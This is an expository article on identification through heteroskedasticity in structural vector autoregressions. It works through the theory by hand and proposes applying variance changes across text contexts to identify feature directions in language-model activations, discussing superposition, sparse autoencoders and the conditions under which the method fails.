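# Can changes in variance across contexts identify interpretable directions in neural network activations?

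## What problem do structural economic models and neural network activations share?

Identification through heteroskedasticity is an econometric technique for separating causes that economists can observe only as a mixture. They measure prices, output and interest rates, each of which moves for several reasons at once, and want to identify the separate disturbances behind the movements. The technique uses heteroskedasticity, meaning variances that differ between periods or groups. If one disturbance becomes more volatile and another does not, the variances and covariances of the measured variables change, which gives economists information about the separate disturbances.

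People who study the inside of neural networks also try to separate a mixture into its parts. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and many researchers suspect that each list is a sum of simpler parts, each representing some property of the text. The proposal is to group the lists by kind of text (code, legal prose, French), treat each kind as an economist treats a calm or turbulent period, and separate the parts in the same way.

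### Shocks and the matrix that mixes them

Take the monthly price of some good and the quantity traded. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each of the two from the recent past of both:

price = constant + a₁ × last month's price + a₂ × last month's quantity + x₁

quantity = constant + a₃ × last month's price + a₄ × last month's quantity + x₂

Ordinary regression estimates the coefficients and leaves the residuals x₁ and x₂, which *Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001) describes as the "surprise" movements in the variables. A surprise rise in the price could come from buyers wanting more of the good or from a producer shutting down, so the price residual alone does not identify the cause. Either event also changes the quantity.

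Economists call the underlying events structural shocks. *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation* (Ramey, 2016) follows Ben Bernanke's older definition of shocks as primitive outside forces that are uncorrelated with each other and economically meaningful. Suppose a geopolitical crisis starts a war, and government spending and interest rates move together in response. On Ramey's account, the shock is the crisis, not the resulting changes in spending and interest rates.

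A structural vector autoregression (SVAR) is a VAR with the shocks written in. The residuals x are a mixture of the current shocks s:

x = B s

Economists call B the impact matrix because each column lists how much every variable moves when one particular shock rises by one unit. In the teaching note *Identification through Heteroskedasticity in One Lemma*, Milunovich (2026) derives B for a simple market. Demand is q = −βp + s₁ and supply is q = αp + s₂, where p and q are the price and quantity surprises. Solving the two equations gives p = (s₁ − s₂)/(α + β) and q = (αs₁ + βs₂)/(α + β), so each variable depends on both shocks. Recovering the shocks as s = B⁻¹x requires knowing B, which is hard to find.

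### Why one covariance matrix leaves B open

The shocks have no natural unit, so one may measure each in multiples of its own standard deviation and give it a variance of one. The covariance matrix of the residuals, which collects their variances and covariances, is then Σ = BB', where the prime marks a transpose. Now let Q be any rotation, so that QQ' is the identity matrix. Then

(BQ)(BQ)' = BQQ'B' = BB'

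The matrix BQ fits the covariances exactly as well as B does. Its shocks, Q′s, are also uncorrelated with variance one, and multiplying them by BQ gives the same x as before. This is a standard theorem. *A Structural Matrix Autoregression Framework for International Spillovers* (2026) says that it leaves infinitely many observationally equivalent structural models, and *Large SVARs* (2025) treats each Q as a choice of one of these models.

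Counting equations and unknowns gives the same answer. With two variables, Σ contains three separate numbers (two variances and one covariance), but B has four entries. Σ therefore leaves one number undetermined, the angle of the rotation. Other ways of setting up the problem also have four unknowns. Milunovich counts two slopes and two shock variances, while Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian, in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, fix the diagonal of B at one and count its other two entries and the two shock variances. With d variables, d(d − 1)/2 angles are undetermined, which is about 8.4 million for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

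Rotating B can change what the model implies about a market without changing the covariance matrix. Suppose, as an invented example, that both slopes in the market equal one and both shocks have variance one. A unit of extra demand then raises price and quantity by a half each, and a unit of extra supply lowers the price by a half and raises the quantity by a half. Price and quantity each have variance one half and are uncorrelated. If B is rotated by 45 degrees, one shock moves only the price and the other only the quantity, as though buyers bought the same amount at any price, but the covariance matrix is identical. Ramey makes a similar point about government spending and GDP: a zero correlation between them would appear if neither affected the other, but could also appear if both effects were large and had opposite signs.

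The same thing happens with real data. Stock and Watson fitted a model of inflation, unemployment and the interest rate to quarterly US figures from 1960 to 2000, then estimated the effect of a surprise one-point rise in the interest rate under two assumptions about how the Federal Reserve behaves. The rise adds about 0.2 percentage points to unemployment, mostly in the third year, if the Fed reacts to past inflation and unemployment, but 0.5 points within a year if it reacts to forecasts of them. Both estimates use the same residuals and covariances, so they differ only because of the identifying assumption.

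Economists usually supply the missing information with assumptions of this kind. According to Ramey, the most common is an ordering, which assumes that some variable does not respond to the others within the month or quarter and so sets entries of B to zero. Stock and Watson note that n variables allow n! orderings, so three variables give six models. Economists have to choose one using theory or knowledge of institutions. Two other sources of information rely on statistical assumptions instead of assumptions about the economy. One is the shape of the distribution beyond its covariances, which helps when the shocks are mutually independent and not Gaussian (bell-shaped). The other is a change in the shocks' variances, which helps because a single B must then fit several covariance matrices.

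### Activations and the idea that features are directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation, a vector of d numbers, for each token. A feature is a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the presence of a cat, that the network is thought to represent inside the activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, every feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this sum as a matrix of directions times a vector of feature values, which has the same form as the structural economic model x = B s, with features in place of shocks.

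The hypothesis has decent but incomplete support. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites as evidence the success of linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and of steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output). The survey also lists counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly, and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

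Even if this assumption holds, the directions are still unknown. The covariance matrix of the activations does not determine them, just as a covariance matrix does not determine the impact matrix in a structural economic model. The network's own coordinates don't always identify them either. Barez and colleagues distinguish places in a network where the axes matter, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, from places where they don't. The axes don't matter in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, because one could rotate them and adjust the weights that read and write the stream without changing the computation.

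Standard tools choose a definite set of axes by convention. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Whitening rescales the data until the covariance matrix is the identity, and any further rotation leaves that matrix unchanged.

As a made-up example, suppose a two-dimensional activation contains a "cat" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "happy" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), uncorrelated and each with variance one. The activation's covariance matrix has variances 1.36 and 0.64 and covariance 0.48. Its first principal component points along (2, 1), halfway between the two features, and the second is perpendicular to the first. PCA has found the sum and difference of the two feature directions instead of the directions themselves. It requires perpendicular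 components, but the cat and happy directions that produced the data are not perpendicular.

So covariances cannot rank these bases, though some may be more useful than others. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) whitened the representations of a network trained on microscope images of cells, then used a classifier to detect whether an experiment had targeted the gene MTOR. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.690 on the principal axes, 0.679 after a random rotation, and 0.705 after a rotation chosen by independent component analysis, a method that uses information beyond covariances to look for statistically independent coordinates. All three versions have the same covariance matrix, and the small differences in score come only from the rotation.

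### Writing directions and reading directions

"The direction of a feature" can mean two different vectors with different uses. A column of B is a writing direction, which shows how the activation changes when one coefficient rises. Measuring a coefficient from the activation requires a reading direction, which is a row of the inverse of B. Garg and colleagues call these representation vectors and probe vectors, respectively.

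If the columns of B are at right angles and of length one, the reading and writing directions are the same. Otherwise they differ, as the cat and happy features show. Someone who measures "cat" by projecting the activation onto its writing direction (1, 0) gets the cat coefficient plus 0.6 times the happy coefficient, so a happy text with no cat in it gets a nonzero cat measurement. The correct reading direction is (1, −0.75), because its dot product is one with the cat writing direction and zero with the happy writing direction. It tilts away from the cat writing direction because a reading direction must be at right angles to the other features' writing directions.

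The opposite mistake is to steer with a reading direction. Adding (1, −0.75) to the activation raises the cat coefficient by about 1.56 and lowers the happy coefficient by about 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) raises the cat coefficient by one and does not change the happy coefficient. The error is moderate when the two features are 53 degrees apart, but Garg and colleagues prove that it can be much worse. In some arrangements, every feature can be read with good accuracy even though its reading and writing directions are almost perpendicular. They also prove that this cannot happen if all the vectors have length close to one.

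### More features than dimensions

The inverse of B exists only if there are as many features as dimensions, but many researchers think there are far more features. Superposition is the representation of m features in d dimensions with m greater than d, which forces the features' directions to overlap. It can work because few features are present in any one text. Garg and colleagues prove that if only a small number are active at once, a layer can store a number of features exponential in its dimension and still allow approximate linear reading of each. The result shows only that this is possible, and Barez and colleagues call superposition in actual language models a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

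The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, is the standard tool built on that hypothesis. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer vector of coefficients, often four to eight times as long, and its decoder multiplies those coefficients by a learned dictionary of directions to rebuild the activation. Training penalises the rebuilding error and, in the classic version, the total size of the coefficients, so that only a few are active for any token. The decoder's columns serve as writing directions and the encoder's weights as reading directions. Garg and colleagues remark that the difference between the two sets has caused some confusion about which holds the "true" features. An SAE resolves the rotation problem by favouring sparse coefficients, though different training runs can produce different directions.

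### The proposed correspondence

Variance changes would settle it by other means. The translation from economics runs as follows, with k numbering the regimes or contexts.

| In a structural economic model | In a neural network | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals in one period | Activation for one token, minus the average | x |
| Structural shock | Feature coefficient | an entry of s |
| Impact matrix | Writing directions of the features | B |
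| Volatility regime: periods over which each shock keeps one variance | Context: a class of inputs such as code or legal text | k |
| Variances of the shocks in a regime | Variances of the coefficients in a context | diagonal of Λ_k |
| Shocks uncorrelated within each regime | Coefficients uncorrelated within each context | Λ_k is diagonal |
| Impact matrix constant across regimes | Directions constant across contexts | one B for every k |

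Together, the rows of the table give one equation for the covariance matrix in each regime or context, Σ_k = BΛ_kB'. The last two rows are the substantive assumptions. In economics, shocks are uncorrelated by definition, at least as Ramey defines them. The definition of a feature has no such requirement, so for activations the lack of correlation is a claim about the network and the text, as is the constancy of the directions.

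### Three meanings of "identified"

Suppose the procedure returns a set of directions. Whether they are "identified" depends on which literature one is reading.

Identifiability may mean that the result is reproducible across runs. Nelson and colleagues call this statistical identifiability, meaning that retraining the model produces the same representation up to some simple transformation. They compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and measured the average mismatch between their representations as a fraction of the representations' overall spread. The mismatch was 0.219 when they could only reorder the coordinates and 0.150 when they could also rotate and rescale, so differences in the choice and scaling of axes accounted for roughly a third of it. Reproducibility is useful, but a reproducible result can still be wrong. PCA gives the same answer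 every time on a fixed set of activations, and in the example above that answer was wrong.

In econometrics, "identified" means unique under a model. Nelson and colleagues trace this usage to a 1950 paper by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated the distribution of the observed variables. Here, "identified" without qualification means that, under the model, the distribution of the data determines the directions up to their sign, scale and order. If the data arose as the model assumes, the unique answer is also the true one, which Nelson and colleagues call structural identifiability. Otherwise, uniqueness guarantees much less. For example, Nelson and colleagues point out that a straight line fitted to a curved relationship has a unique slope, although the relationship itself has no single slope.

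Many users of interpretability methods want a direction that matches a concept a person can name, but a unique direction need not match one. Montiel Olea and colleagues observe that even after statistical methods separate the shocks in an economic model, someone has to use economic reasoning to tell which is which, and Milunovich notes that covariances alone never determine the labels. In a neural network there may be no label to find, since Barez and colleagues allow that a model may use concepts that people have no words for. A direction that people can name is not necessarily unique either. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may represent refusal too.

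## How do changes in variance identify structural shocks?

The idea that variability can separate two causes is older than the VAR. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published a statistical "law of demand" for pig iron in which the price rose with the amount sold. Philip Wright reviewed the book the next year and suspected that Moore had found something closer to a supply curve. Moore attributed economic cycles to rainfall, which probably affects the demand for iron through business conditions. If demand shifts while supply stays fixed, the recorded prices and quantities trace out the supply curve. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025) retell the episode in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* as background to the appendix that Wright later wrote for a book on tariffs.

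That appendix, Wright (1928), *Effects of a duty on price and output*, is best known for introducing instrumental variables, which are outside factors, such as crop yields, that shift one curve but not the other. Wright also proposed a method that needs no outside factor, for cases where demand conditions vary far more than supply conditions and supply is as likely to shift one way as the other. Wright took every pair of successive observations in which price and output moved in the same direction, divided the percentage change in output by the percentage change in price, and used the median of these ratios as the elasticity of supply. This gave 1.65 for butter and 1.88 for flaxseed, compared with 1.43 and 2.39 using instrumental variables. Wright advised against putting much confidence in any of these numbers, since the data included the war years.

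The method works well only if one shock varies much more than the other. In the market of the previous section, where both slopes equal one, a regression of quantity on price has slope (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the demand and supply shocks. If v₁ is a hundred times v₂, the regression gives 0.98, close to the true supply slope of 1, but if v₁ is only twice v₂, it gives 0.33. The modern method compares two periods instead, and neither shock has to dominate in either.

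### Two regimes, worked by hand

In the market with both slopes equal to one,

p = (s₁ − s₂)/2 and q = (s₁ + s₂)/2

In regime 1 both shocks have variance 1, as before, so Σ_1 is 0.5 times the identity matrix. In regime 2 the demand shock has variance 4 and the supply shock has variance 2. Price and quantity each have variance (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5, and their covariance is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

Regime 2 rules out the rival model from the previous section, in which one shock moves only the price and the other only the quantity. In that model, price and quantity are uncorrelated however large the shocks are, but in regime 2 their covariance is 0.5.

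We can find the model that fits both regimes by comparing how much the variance of different weighted sums of price and quantity grew. The variances of price and quantity themselves both tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5. The demand and supply shocks are also weighted sums of price and quantity, and their variances grew by factors of 4 and 2. Any other weighted sum contains some of each shock, and because the shocks are uncorrelated in both regimes, its growth factor is a weighted average of 4 and 2. The two shocks are therefore the weighted sums whose variance grew most and least.

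Finding those extremes is a generalised eigenvalue problem. It asks for weights a and numbers λ that satisfy

Σ_2 a = λ Σ_1 a

A nonzero solution exists only if the determinant of Σ_2 − λΣ_1 is zero, which here means

(1.5 − 0.5λ)² − 0.5² = 0

so λ is 4 or 2. With λ = 4 the equation reduces to equal weights on price and quantity, and p + q is the demand shock s₁. With λ = 2 the weights are equal and opposite, and q − p is the supply shock s₂. These are the reading directions. Stacking them as the rows of a matrix and inverting it gives the writing directions, (0.5, 0.5) for demand and (−0.5, 0.5) for supply. The calculation used only the two covariance matrices, and it returned both slopes.

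If both variances instead rise to 4, then Σ_2 = 4Σ_1, every vector solves the equation with λ = 4, and the rival model fits again. The second period only rescales the covariance matrix of the first, so it adds no information about the slopes.

The market's writing directions are at right angles, but those of features in activations need not be, as with the cat and happy features in the previous section. Suppose that in a second context the variance of the cat coefficient rises from 1 to 3 while that of the happy coefficient stays at 1. The covariance matrix in the first context had variances 1.36 and 0.64 and covariance 0.48. In the second context, the first variance rises to 3.36 and the other entries stay the same. For a = (1, −0.75), the product Σ_1a is (1, 0) and Σ_2a is (3, 0), so a is a solution with λ = 3. This is the cat feature's reading direction from the previous section. The other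 solution, (0, 1.25), has λ = 1 and reads the happy coefficient.

### How economists and engineers arrived at the method

The general result came to economics from finance. A factor model treats the returns on many assets as mixtures of a few common factors, and it has the same rotation problem as a structural VAR. Sentana and Fiorentini (2001), in *Identification, estimation and testing of conditionally heteroskedastic factor models*, showed that accounting for changes in the factors' variances eases that problem. They had noted in a 1997 working paper that the result also applies to vector autoregressions.

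Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, gave the two-regime version that most applied work starts from and proved that it is just identified, meaning that the data supply exactly as many equations as there are unknowns. He applied it to the returns on Argentine, Brazilian and Mexican government bonds. Investors trade these bonds side by side, so bad news about one country can move all three prices at once. Identifying the shocks with an ordering would require assuming that one country's bonds do not respond to another's in the same period, which is hard to defend. An instrument would have to move one country's bonds without affecting the others'. Rigobon's method needs a weaker assumption, for example that a crisis that begins in Mexico raises the variance of the Mexican shock by a larger factor than the variance of the Argentine one.

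The first version, a working paper from January 2000, covered only Argentina and Mexico, and the estimates were fairly stable when Rigobon redefined the regimes. Algebra suggests why. Suppose a quarter of the days in each group in the market example belong in the other. The covariance matrix of each group is then a weighted average of BΛ_1B' and BΛ_2B', which is still B times a diagonal matrix times B'. The shock variances become 1.75 and 1.25 in one group and 3.25 and 1.75 in the other, so the growth factors shrink from 4 and 2 to about 1.86 and 1.4, but the solutions are still p + q and q − p. Sorting mistakes therefore make the estimates less precise but don't change the directions, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to the shocks.

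A change in the impact matrix B would be a more serious problem. In *The Curse of Non-Investment Grade Countries* (2001), Rigobon studied how Mexico's upgrade to investment grade in March 2000 affected the way shocks passed between Mexico and Argentina. If the upgrade changed that transmission, B differs between the periods before and after it, and treating them as two regimes of one model would be a mistake.

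Engineers working on sound had meanwhile found the same thing. In blind source separation, several microphones each record a different mixture of several voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing how they were mixed. Hyvärinen (2001), in *Blind source separation by nonstationarity of variance*, explains that most methods relied either on the non-Gaussian shape of the signals or on each signal's correlation with its own past. He credits Matsuoka and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Net for Blind Separation of Nonstationary Signals*, with a third route, which uses the fact that voices get louder and softer over time. They trained a small network on the mixtures with a loss that changes over time and reaches its minimum only when the network's outputs are uncorrelated with each other. One set of weights has to do this as the loudness of the sources changes, which is the requirement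 that one B fit every regime.

Pham and Cardoso (2001), in *Blind separation of instantaneous mixtures of nonstationary sources*, derived the method from maximum likelihood and turned it into joint diagonalisation. Their algorithm cuts the recording into blocks, computes a covariance matrix for each, and searches for the one change of coordinates that makes all the matrices as nearly diagonal as possible. They also noted that the sources need not be nonstationary, as long as each recorded signal has an envelope that rises and falls. Likewise, applying the method to a language model requires the variances to differ between the groups of tokens collected, but it doesn't require a theory of why they differ.

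In the same year as Rigobon's article, Parra and Sajda (2003), in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, solved the two-matrix case in two lines of code and applied it to artificial mixtures of speech and recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They warned that the solution is not robust to estimation errors, because two matrices provide only just enough information to determine the mixing coefficients.

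### Which shocks the variances identify

With more than two shocks, some variances may change by the same factor, others by different factors, and some not at all. Milunovich collects the results for all these cases in one lemma and proves it using only elementary matrix algebra. Milunovich says the lemma isn't new. Earlier papers had proved its parts separately and under different conditions.

Suppose there are d variables, d shocks and K regimes, and that B has an inverse. Within each regime, the shocks have mean zero and are uncorrelated. The variance of shock j in regime k is λ_jk, the jth diagonal entry of Λ_k. The unit of each shock is arbitrary, so we can choose it to make the shock's variance average one across regimes, with each regime weighted by its share of the observations. The average covariance matrix is then Σ_avg = BB'.

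The variance path of shock j is the list λ_j1, …, λ_jK after this scaling. Two shocks share a path exactly when their variances change in the same proportions. In the market example, with half the data in each regime, the two shocks have different paths. The demand shock's variances of 1 and 4 become 0.4 and 1.6, and the supply shock's variances of 1 and 2 become 0.67 and 1.33. If both shocks' variances went from 1 to 4, both paths would be (0.4, 1.6). All shocks whose variance never changes share the path (1, 1, …, 1).

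Changes in variance identify a shock's writing direction, up to its sign and its place in the order, if and only if no other shock has the same variance path. They identify shocks that share a path only as a group, up to a rotation within that group.

To prove this, suppose another matrix C with diagonal variance matrices M_k, scaled in the same way, produces the same covariances, so that CM_kC' = BΛ_kB' in every regime. Let G = C⁻¹B, which converts the true shocks into the shocks implied by C.

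1. Multiply both sides by C⁻¹ on the left and by its transpose on the right. This gives M_k = GΛ_kG'. Average over the regimes. Both Λ_k and M_k average to the identity matrix, so GG' is the identity and G is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. So far this is the familiar result for a single covariance matrix.

2. Multiply M_k = GΛ_kG' by G on the right. Since G'G is also the identity, M_kG = GΛ_k. Both M_k and Λ_k are diagonal, so the entry in row i and column j says that the rival shock i's variance times g_ij equals g_ij times λ_jk. This holds in every regime. Either g_ij is zero, or the rival's shock i has the same variance path as the true shock j.

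3. Suppose that no other true shock shares the path of shock j. Column j of G must have a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row i, so the rival's shock i has shock j's path. A second nonzero entry in row i would give another true shock that path as well, which contradicts the assumption. Row i therefore has a single nonzero entry, and because the rows of a rotation have length one, that entry is 1 or −1. The columns have length one too, so column j has no other nonzero entry. Since B = CG, column j of B is column i of C, possibly with its sign reversed. The rival agrees with the truth about shock j.

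4. Suppose instead that n shocks share a path. By step 2, each row of G has its nonzero entries within one such group of columns. The rows belonging to this group are at right angles to each other in an n-dimensional space, so there can be at most n of them. The same limit holds for every group, and the rows number d in all, so each group has exactly as many rows as shocks. Those n rows form a rotation, and the rival's columns for the group are the true ones, rotated among themselves.

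5. Every such rotation really does fit. Within the group, the variance matrix in regime k is one number times the identity, and rotating it changes nothing. The rotated model therefore implies the same Σ_k in every regime, and no amount of data on covariances could tell the two apart.

The "only if" half depends on using only covariances and leaving B unrestricted. An economist may be able to fix the rotation within a block by knowing that some entry of B is zero, or by using the non-Gaussian shape of independent shocks.

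### Identifying some directions and not others

The lemma applies to each shock separately, so the method can identify some shocks without identifying all of them. Milunovich cites work by Bacchiocchi and colleagues on a standard oil market model with three shocks, whose variances changed in October 1987. A test could not reject the hypothesis that two of the variances had changed in the same proportion, so the change identifies only the third shock.

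Partial identification would be useful in a network too. The reading direction of an identified shock can be computed without knowing the rest of B. Because Σ_avg = BB', the inverse of B equals B' times the inverse of Σ_avg, so the reading direction of shock j is the inverse of Σ_avg applied to its writing direction b_j. Suppose an activation of 4,096 numbers has as many features, and only 100 of them have variances that change between contexts, each along its own path. The writing and reading directions of those 100 are identified if the model is right, although about 8.0 million of the original 8.4 million undetermined angles remain, all among the 3,996 features whose variances never change.

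When n features share a path, the covariances still identify the n-dimensional space they span and their total contribution to the covariance matrix. For example, if the variances of two features of computer code grew by the same factor in every context, we could find the plane that contains both directions but not the directions themselves.

The measured variables give little idea of how many shocks changed in variance. Lütkepohl, Shang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Partial Identification of Structural Vector Autoregressions with Non-Centred Stochastic Volatility* that a single shock whose variance changes can make every variable in the system heteroskedastic, if it enters all of them. By the same argument, one feature could change the variance of every coordinate of an activation between English and French text.

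### Counting equations is not enough

Each regime gives d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. The unknowns are the d² entries of B and one variance for each shock in each regime, minus d because each shock's units are arbitrary.

| Regimes | Equations | Unknowns | With d = 2 | With d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | d(d + 1)/2 | d² | 3 and 4 | 6 and 9 |
| Two | d(d + 1) | d² + d | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
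| Three | 3d(d + 1)/2 | d² + 2d | 9 and 8 | 18 and 15 |

Two regimes balance the count for any number of variables. From the third regime on there are equations to spare, d(d − 1)/2 for each extra regime, and a B that fits them all is some evidence for the model. (With exactly two regimes, some B always fits, whether or not the model is true.)

Having at least as many equations as unknowns is necessary for identification but does not guarantee it, because some equations may repeat others. Milunovich gives the example of three variables and two regimes in which only the first shock's variance changes. The two covariance matrices give twelve equations for ten unknowns, which are the nine entries of B and one variance. Only nine of the equations are independent, because the difference between the matrices is a single number times b₁b₁', and a matrix of that form contains three independent numbers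 instead of six. The equations therefore don't determine the angle of rotation between the two shocks whose variances stayed constant.

Many published theorems impose a stronger condition than the lemma. They require the variance paths and the constant path to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the case of two regimes shows. With two regimes, a path that averages one has only one free number. In the market example, the demand path departs from one by −0.6 and +0.6, and the supply path by −0.33 and +0.33. These departures are proportional, so the paths fail the independence condition, but the two shocks are still identified because the paths are different.

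If independence were necessary, identifying 4,096 directions in activations would take at least 4,096 contexts. Under the lemma, two contexts are enough in principle, provided that all 4,096 variances change by different factors. In practice, with so many factors, many would be close in value and sampling noise would make them hard to tell apart. Economists call this problem weak identification.

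It also means that rank tests, a common statistical check, can mislead. They estimate how many independent ways the covariance matrix changes across regimes. With two regimes that number is at most one, whether the data identify every shock or none.

### Using many regimes at once

The eigenvalue calculation extends to any number of regimes. Give each regime a weight w_k and form the weighted average of the matrices w_kΣ_k, again counting each regime by its share of the data. Call the result Σ_w. Since every Σ_k is BΛ_kB', Σ_w is B times a diagonal matrix times B'. Let μ_j be the jth entry of that diagonal matrix, which is the same weighted average of shock j's variances, and let a_j be shock j's reading direction. Multiplying Σ_avg by a_j gives b_j, and multiplying Σ_w by a_j gives μ_j b_j. Hence

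Σ_w a_j = μ_j Σ_avg a_j

and the reading directions again solve a generalised eigenvalue problem. Putting all the weight on regime 2 reproduces Rigobon's solution.

Each direction is unique if its μ_j differs from all the others, but a poor choice of weights can give two shocks the same μ even though their variances follow different paths. For example, if one shock has variances proportional to 2, 1 and 2 in three equally common regimes, the weights −1, 0 and 1 give it μ = 0, the same as a shock whose variance never changes. The weights 1, 0 and 1 would separate them. Joint diagonalisation avoids the need to choose weights by using all the matrices together.

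Milunovich tested the construction on simulated data with four variables and four shocks, two of which changed variance between two regimes. In one design the changing variances rose by factors of 3 and 1.4. The median angle between the estimated and true reading directions was 32 degrees with 250 observations, 16 with 1,000 and 7 with 4,000. Most of the remaining error came from the shock whose variance changed less, at 9.9 degrees against 3.0 for the other. In a second design both variances tripled, so the two shocks shared a path and the lemma identifies only the plane containing both directions. As the sample grew, the error in that plane fell from 21 degrees to 5, while the angle for the individual directions fell from 25 degrees to 19 and then only to 18.

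### When the regimes have no labels

The approach so far requires someone to sort the observations into regimes. Economists often let the variances change every period instead. The lemma still applies, with k numbering the periods, because it takes the covariance matrices as given. Estimating those matrices from the data is a separate statistical problem.

In GARCH models (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), a shock's variance depends on its recent size and variance, so variance tends to be high after a large shock. Even two shocks with identical GARCH parameters have different variance paths, because each variance depends on that shock's own history, so the model can separate them. B is identified if all shocks but one have GARCH variances. Each period supplies only one observation, too few to estimate that period's covariance matrix, so economists estimate B and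 the GARCH parameters together by likelihood.

In stochastic volatility models, each variance follows its own random path, driven by unobserved disturbances. Lütkepohl and colleagues write the variance as the exponential of ωh, where h is an unobserved series that changes over time and ω measures how strongly the variance responds to it. If ω is zero, the variance is constant, so testing whether the data identify a shock largely amounts to testing whether its ω is zero. Shang and Woźniak (2026) model each shock's variance as switching randomly between levels, separately from the other shocks, and find evidence that such changes identify the US monetary policy shock (*Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity*).

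Identification needs extra assumptions when the variances are hidden. *Conditionally Heteroskedastic Factor Models* considers factor models in which the disturbances outside the common factors may be correlated with each other. The changing covariances of returns cannot identify such a model without strong restrictions on the possible values of the hidden volatilities.

The remaining version lets the variances depend on a measured covariate z. In economics, z might be the size of a firm. For a language model, it might be the position of a token in its document or a score for how formal the text is. Contexts such as code and French are the special case in which z is a label. At each value of z, the data determine a covariance matrix Σ(z), and the shocks with distinct variance functions are identified whatever shape those functions have. Once a reading direction a_j is known, a_j'Σ(z)a_j gives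 the variance of shock j at each z, so one would also learn how a feature's variability depends on the chosen property of the text.

The lemma assumes that the shocks average zero and are uncorrelated at every value of z, so z has to be chosen to satisfy both conditions. If the average activations differ between values of z, they are easy to subtract. Correlation is harder to avoid, and sorting by the activations themselves can create it. For example, suppose someone groups the days in regime 1 of the market by the size of the price change. The price is half the difference between the two shocks, so on days with large price changes the shocks tend to have opposite signs. Within that group they are negatively correlated, even though they are uncorrelated over the whole regime, so the group's covariance matrix no longer has the form BΛB' with Λ diagonal.

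## When does the method fail in economics?

The eigenvalue calculation for two regimes always returns a full set of shocks, whether or not those shocks exist. They are the true shocks only if four conditions hold: the shocks are uncorrelated within each regime, the impact matrix B is the same in both regimes, the shocks' variances change by different factors, and the sorting of observations into regimes does not depend on the shocks. Each condition can fail in economic data, and some failures cannot be detected from the results.

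### Two regimes fit any model

Take any two covariance matrices Σ_1 and Σ_2 that are positive definite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has zero variance. Some B always fits both of them exactly:

1. Write Σ_1 = LL', where L is a triangular matrix. Every positive definite matrix has such a factor.
2. The matrix L⁻¹Σ_2(L⁻¹)' is symmetric, so it equals QΛQ' for some rotation Q and some diagonal matrix Λ.
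3. Set B = LQ. Then BB' = LQQ'L' = Σ_1 and BΛB' = LQΛQ'L' = Σ_2.

This is a standard theorem, and Bacchiocchi, Bastianin and colleagues (2024) use the same steps to compute B in *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs*. The steps produce a B even if the shocks are correlated or the true B changes between regimes, so with two regimes a wrong model fits as well as the right one.

The market example shows how far off the estimates can be. Suppose that in regime 2 the demand and supply shocks have variances 4 and 2, as before, but buyers have also become more sensitive to the price, which changes the slope of demand from −1 to −3. The price then has variance 0.375, the quantity has variance 1.375, and their covariance is −0.125. Comparing this with regime 1, the method estimates a supply slope of 0.12, when the true slope is 1 in both regimes, and a demand slope of −8.1, when the true slope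 is −1 in regime 1 and −3 in regime 2. It also estimates that the variance of the demand shock is 28 per cent lower in regime 2, when it quadrupled. There is no sign of these errors in the output, because the fit is exact and the two estimated growth factors, 2.8 and 0.72, are far apart.

Correlated shocks cause similar errors. Suppose both slopes are still one in magnitude and the variances are still 4 and 2, but some event in regime 2 moves demand and supply together, giving their shocks a covariance of 1 (a correlation of 0.35). The method then gives a supply slope of 2.4 and a demand slope of −0.41, again with an exact fit.

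A third regime makes the model testable. Each regime after the second adds d(d − 1)/2 more equations than unknowns, so K regimes give (K − 2)d(d − 1)/2 restrictions to test. The market with three regimes has one restriction. Suppose that in the third regime the shocks are uncorrelated again and have variances 2 and 4. Regimes 1 and 3 give the true slopes of 1 and −1, but regimes 1 and 2 gave 2.4 and −0.41, so no single B fits all three. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend this check in general. The eigenvectors should stay the same between any two periods, although the eigenvalues may change.

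The extra regime tests the model only if Σ_3 is not a weighted average of Σ_1 and Σ_2. If it is, any B that fits the first two regimes also fits the third, so the added restrictions hold automatically. Splitting one volatile period into two similar halves therefore increases the number of restrictions without testing the model. The check also fails to detect correlated demand and supply shocks if both are fixed mixtures of the same two uncorrelated disturbances. One matrix then fits every regime, but its columns give the effects of the disturbances rather than those of the demand and supply shocks.

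### Variances that change together

Montiel Olea and colleagues describe a simple model in which variances change a great deal but the changes identify nothing. Each shock is the product of its own component and a volatility that all shocks share at any date. When this volatility rises, every shock grows by the same factor, which only rescales the covariance matrix. They consider this consistent with the Covid recession and with the Great Moderation, the long calm in the US economy that began in the 1980s.

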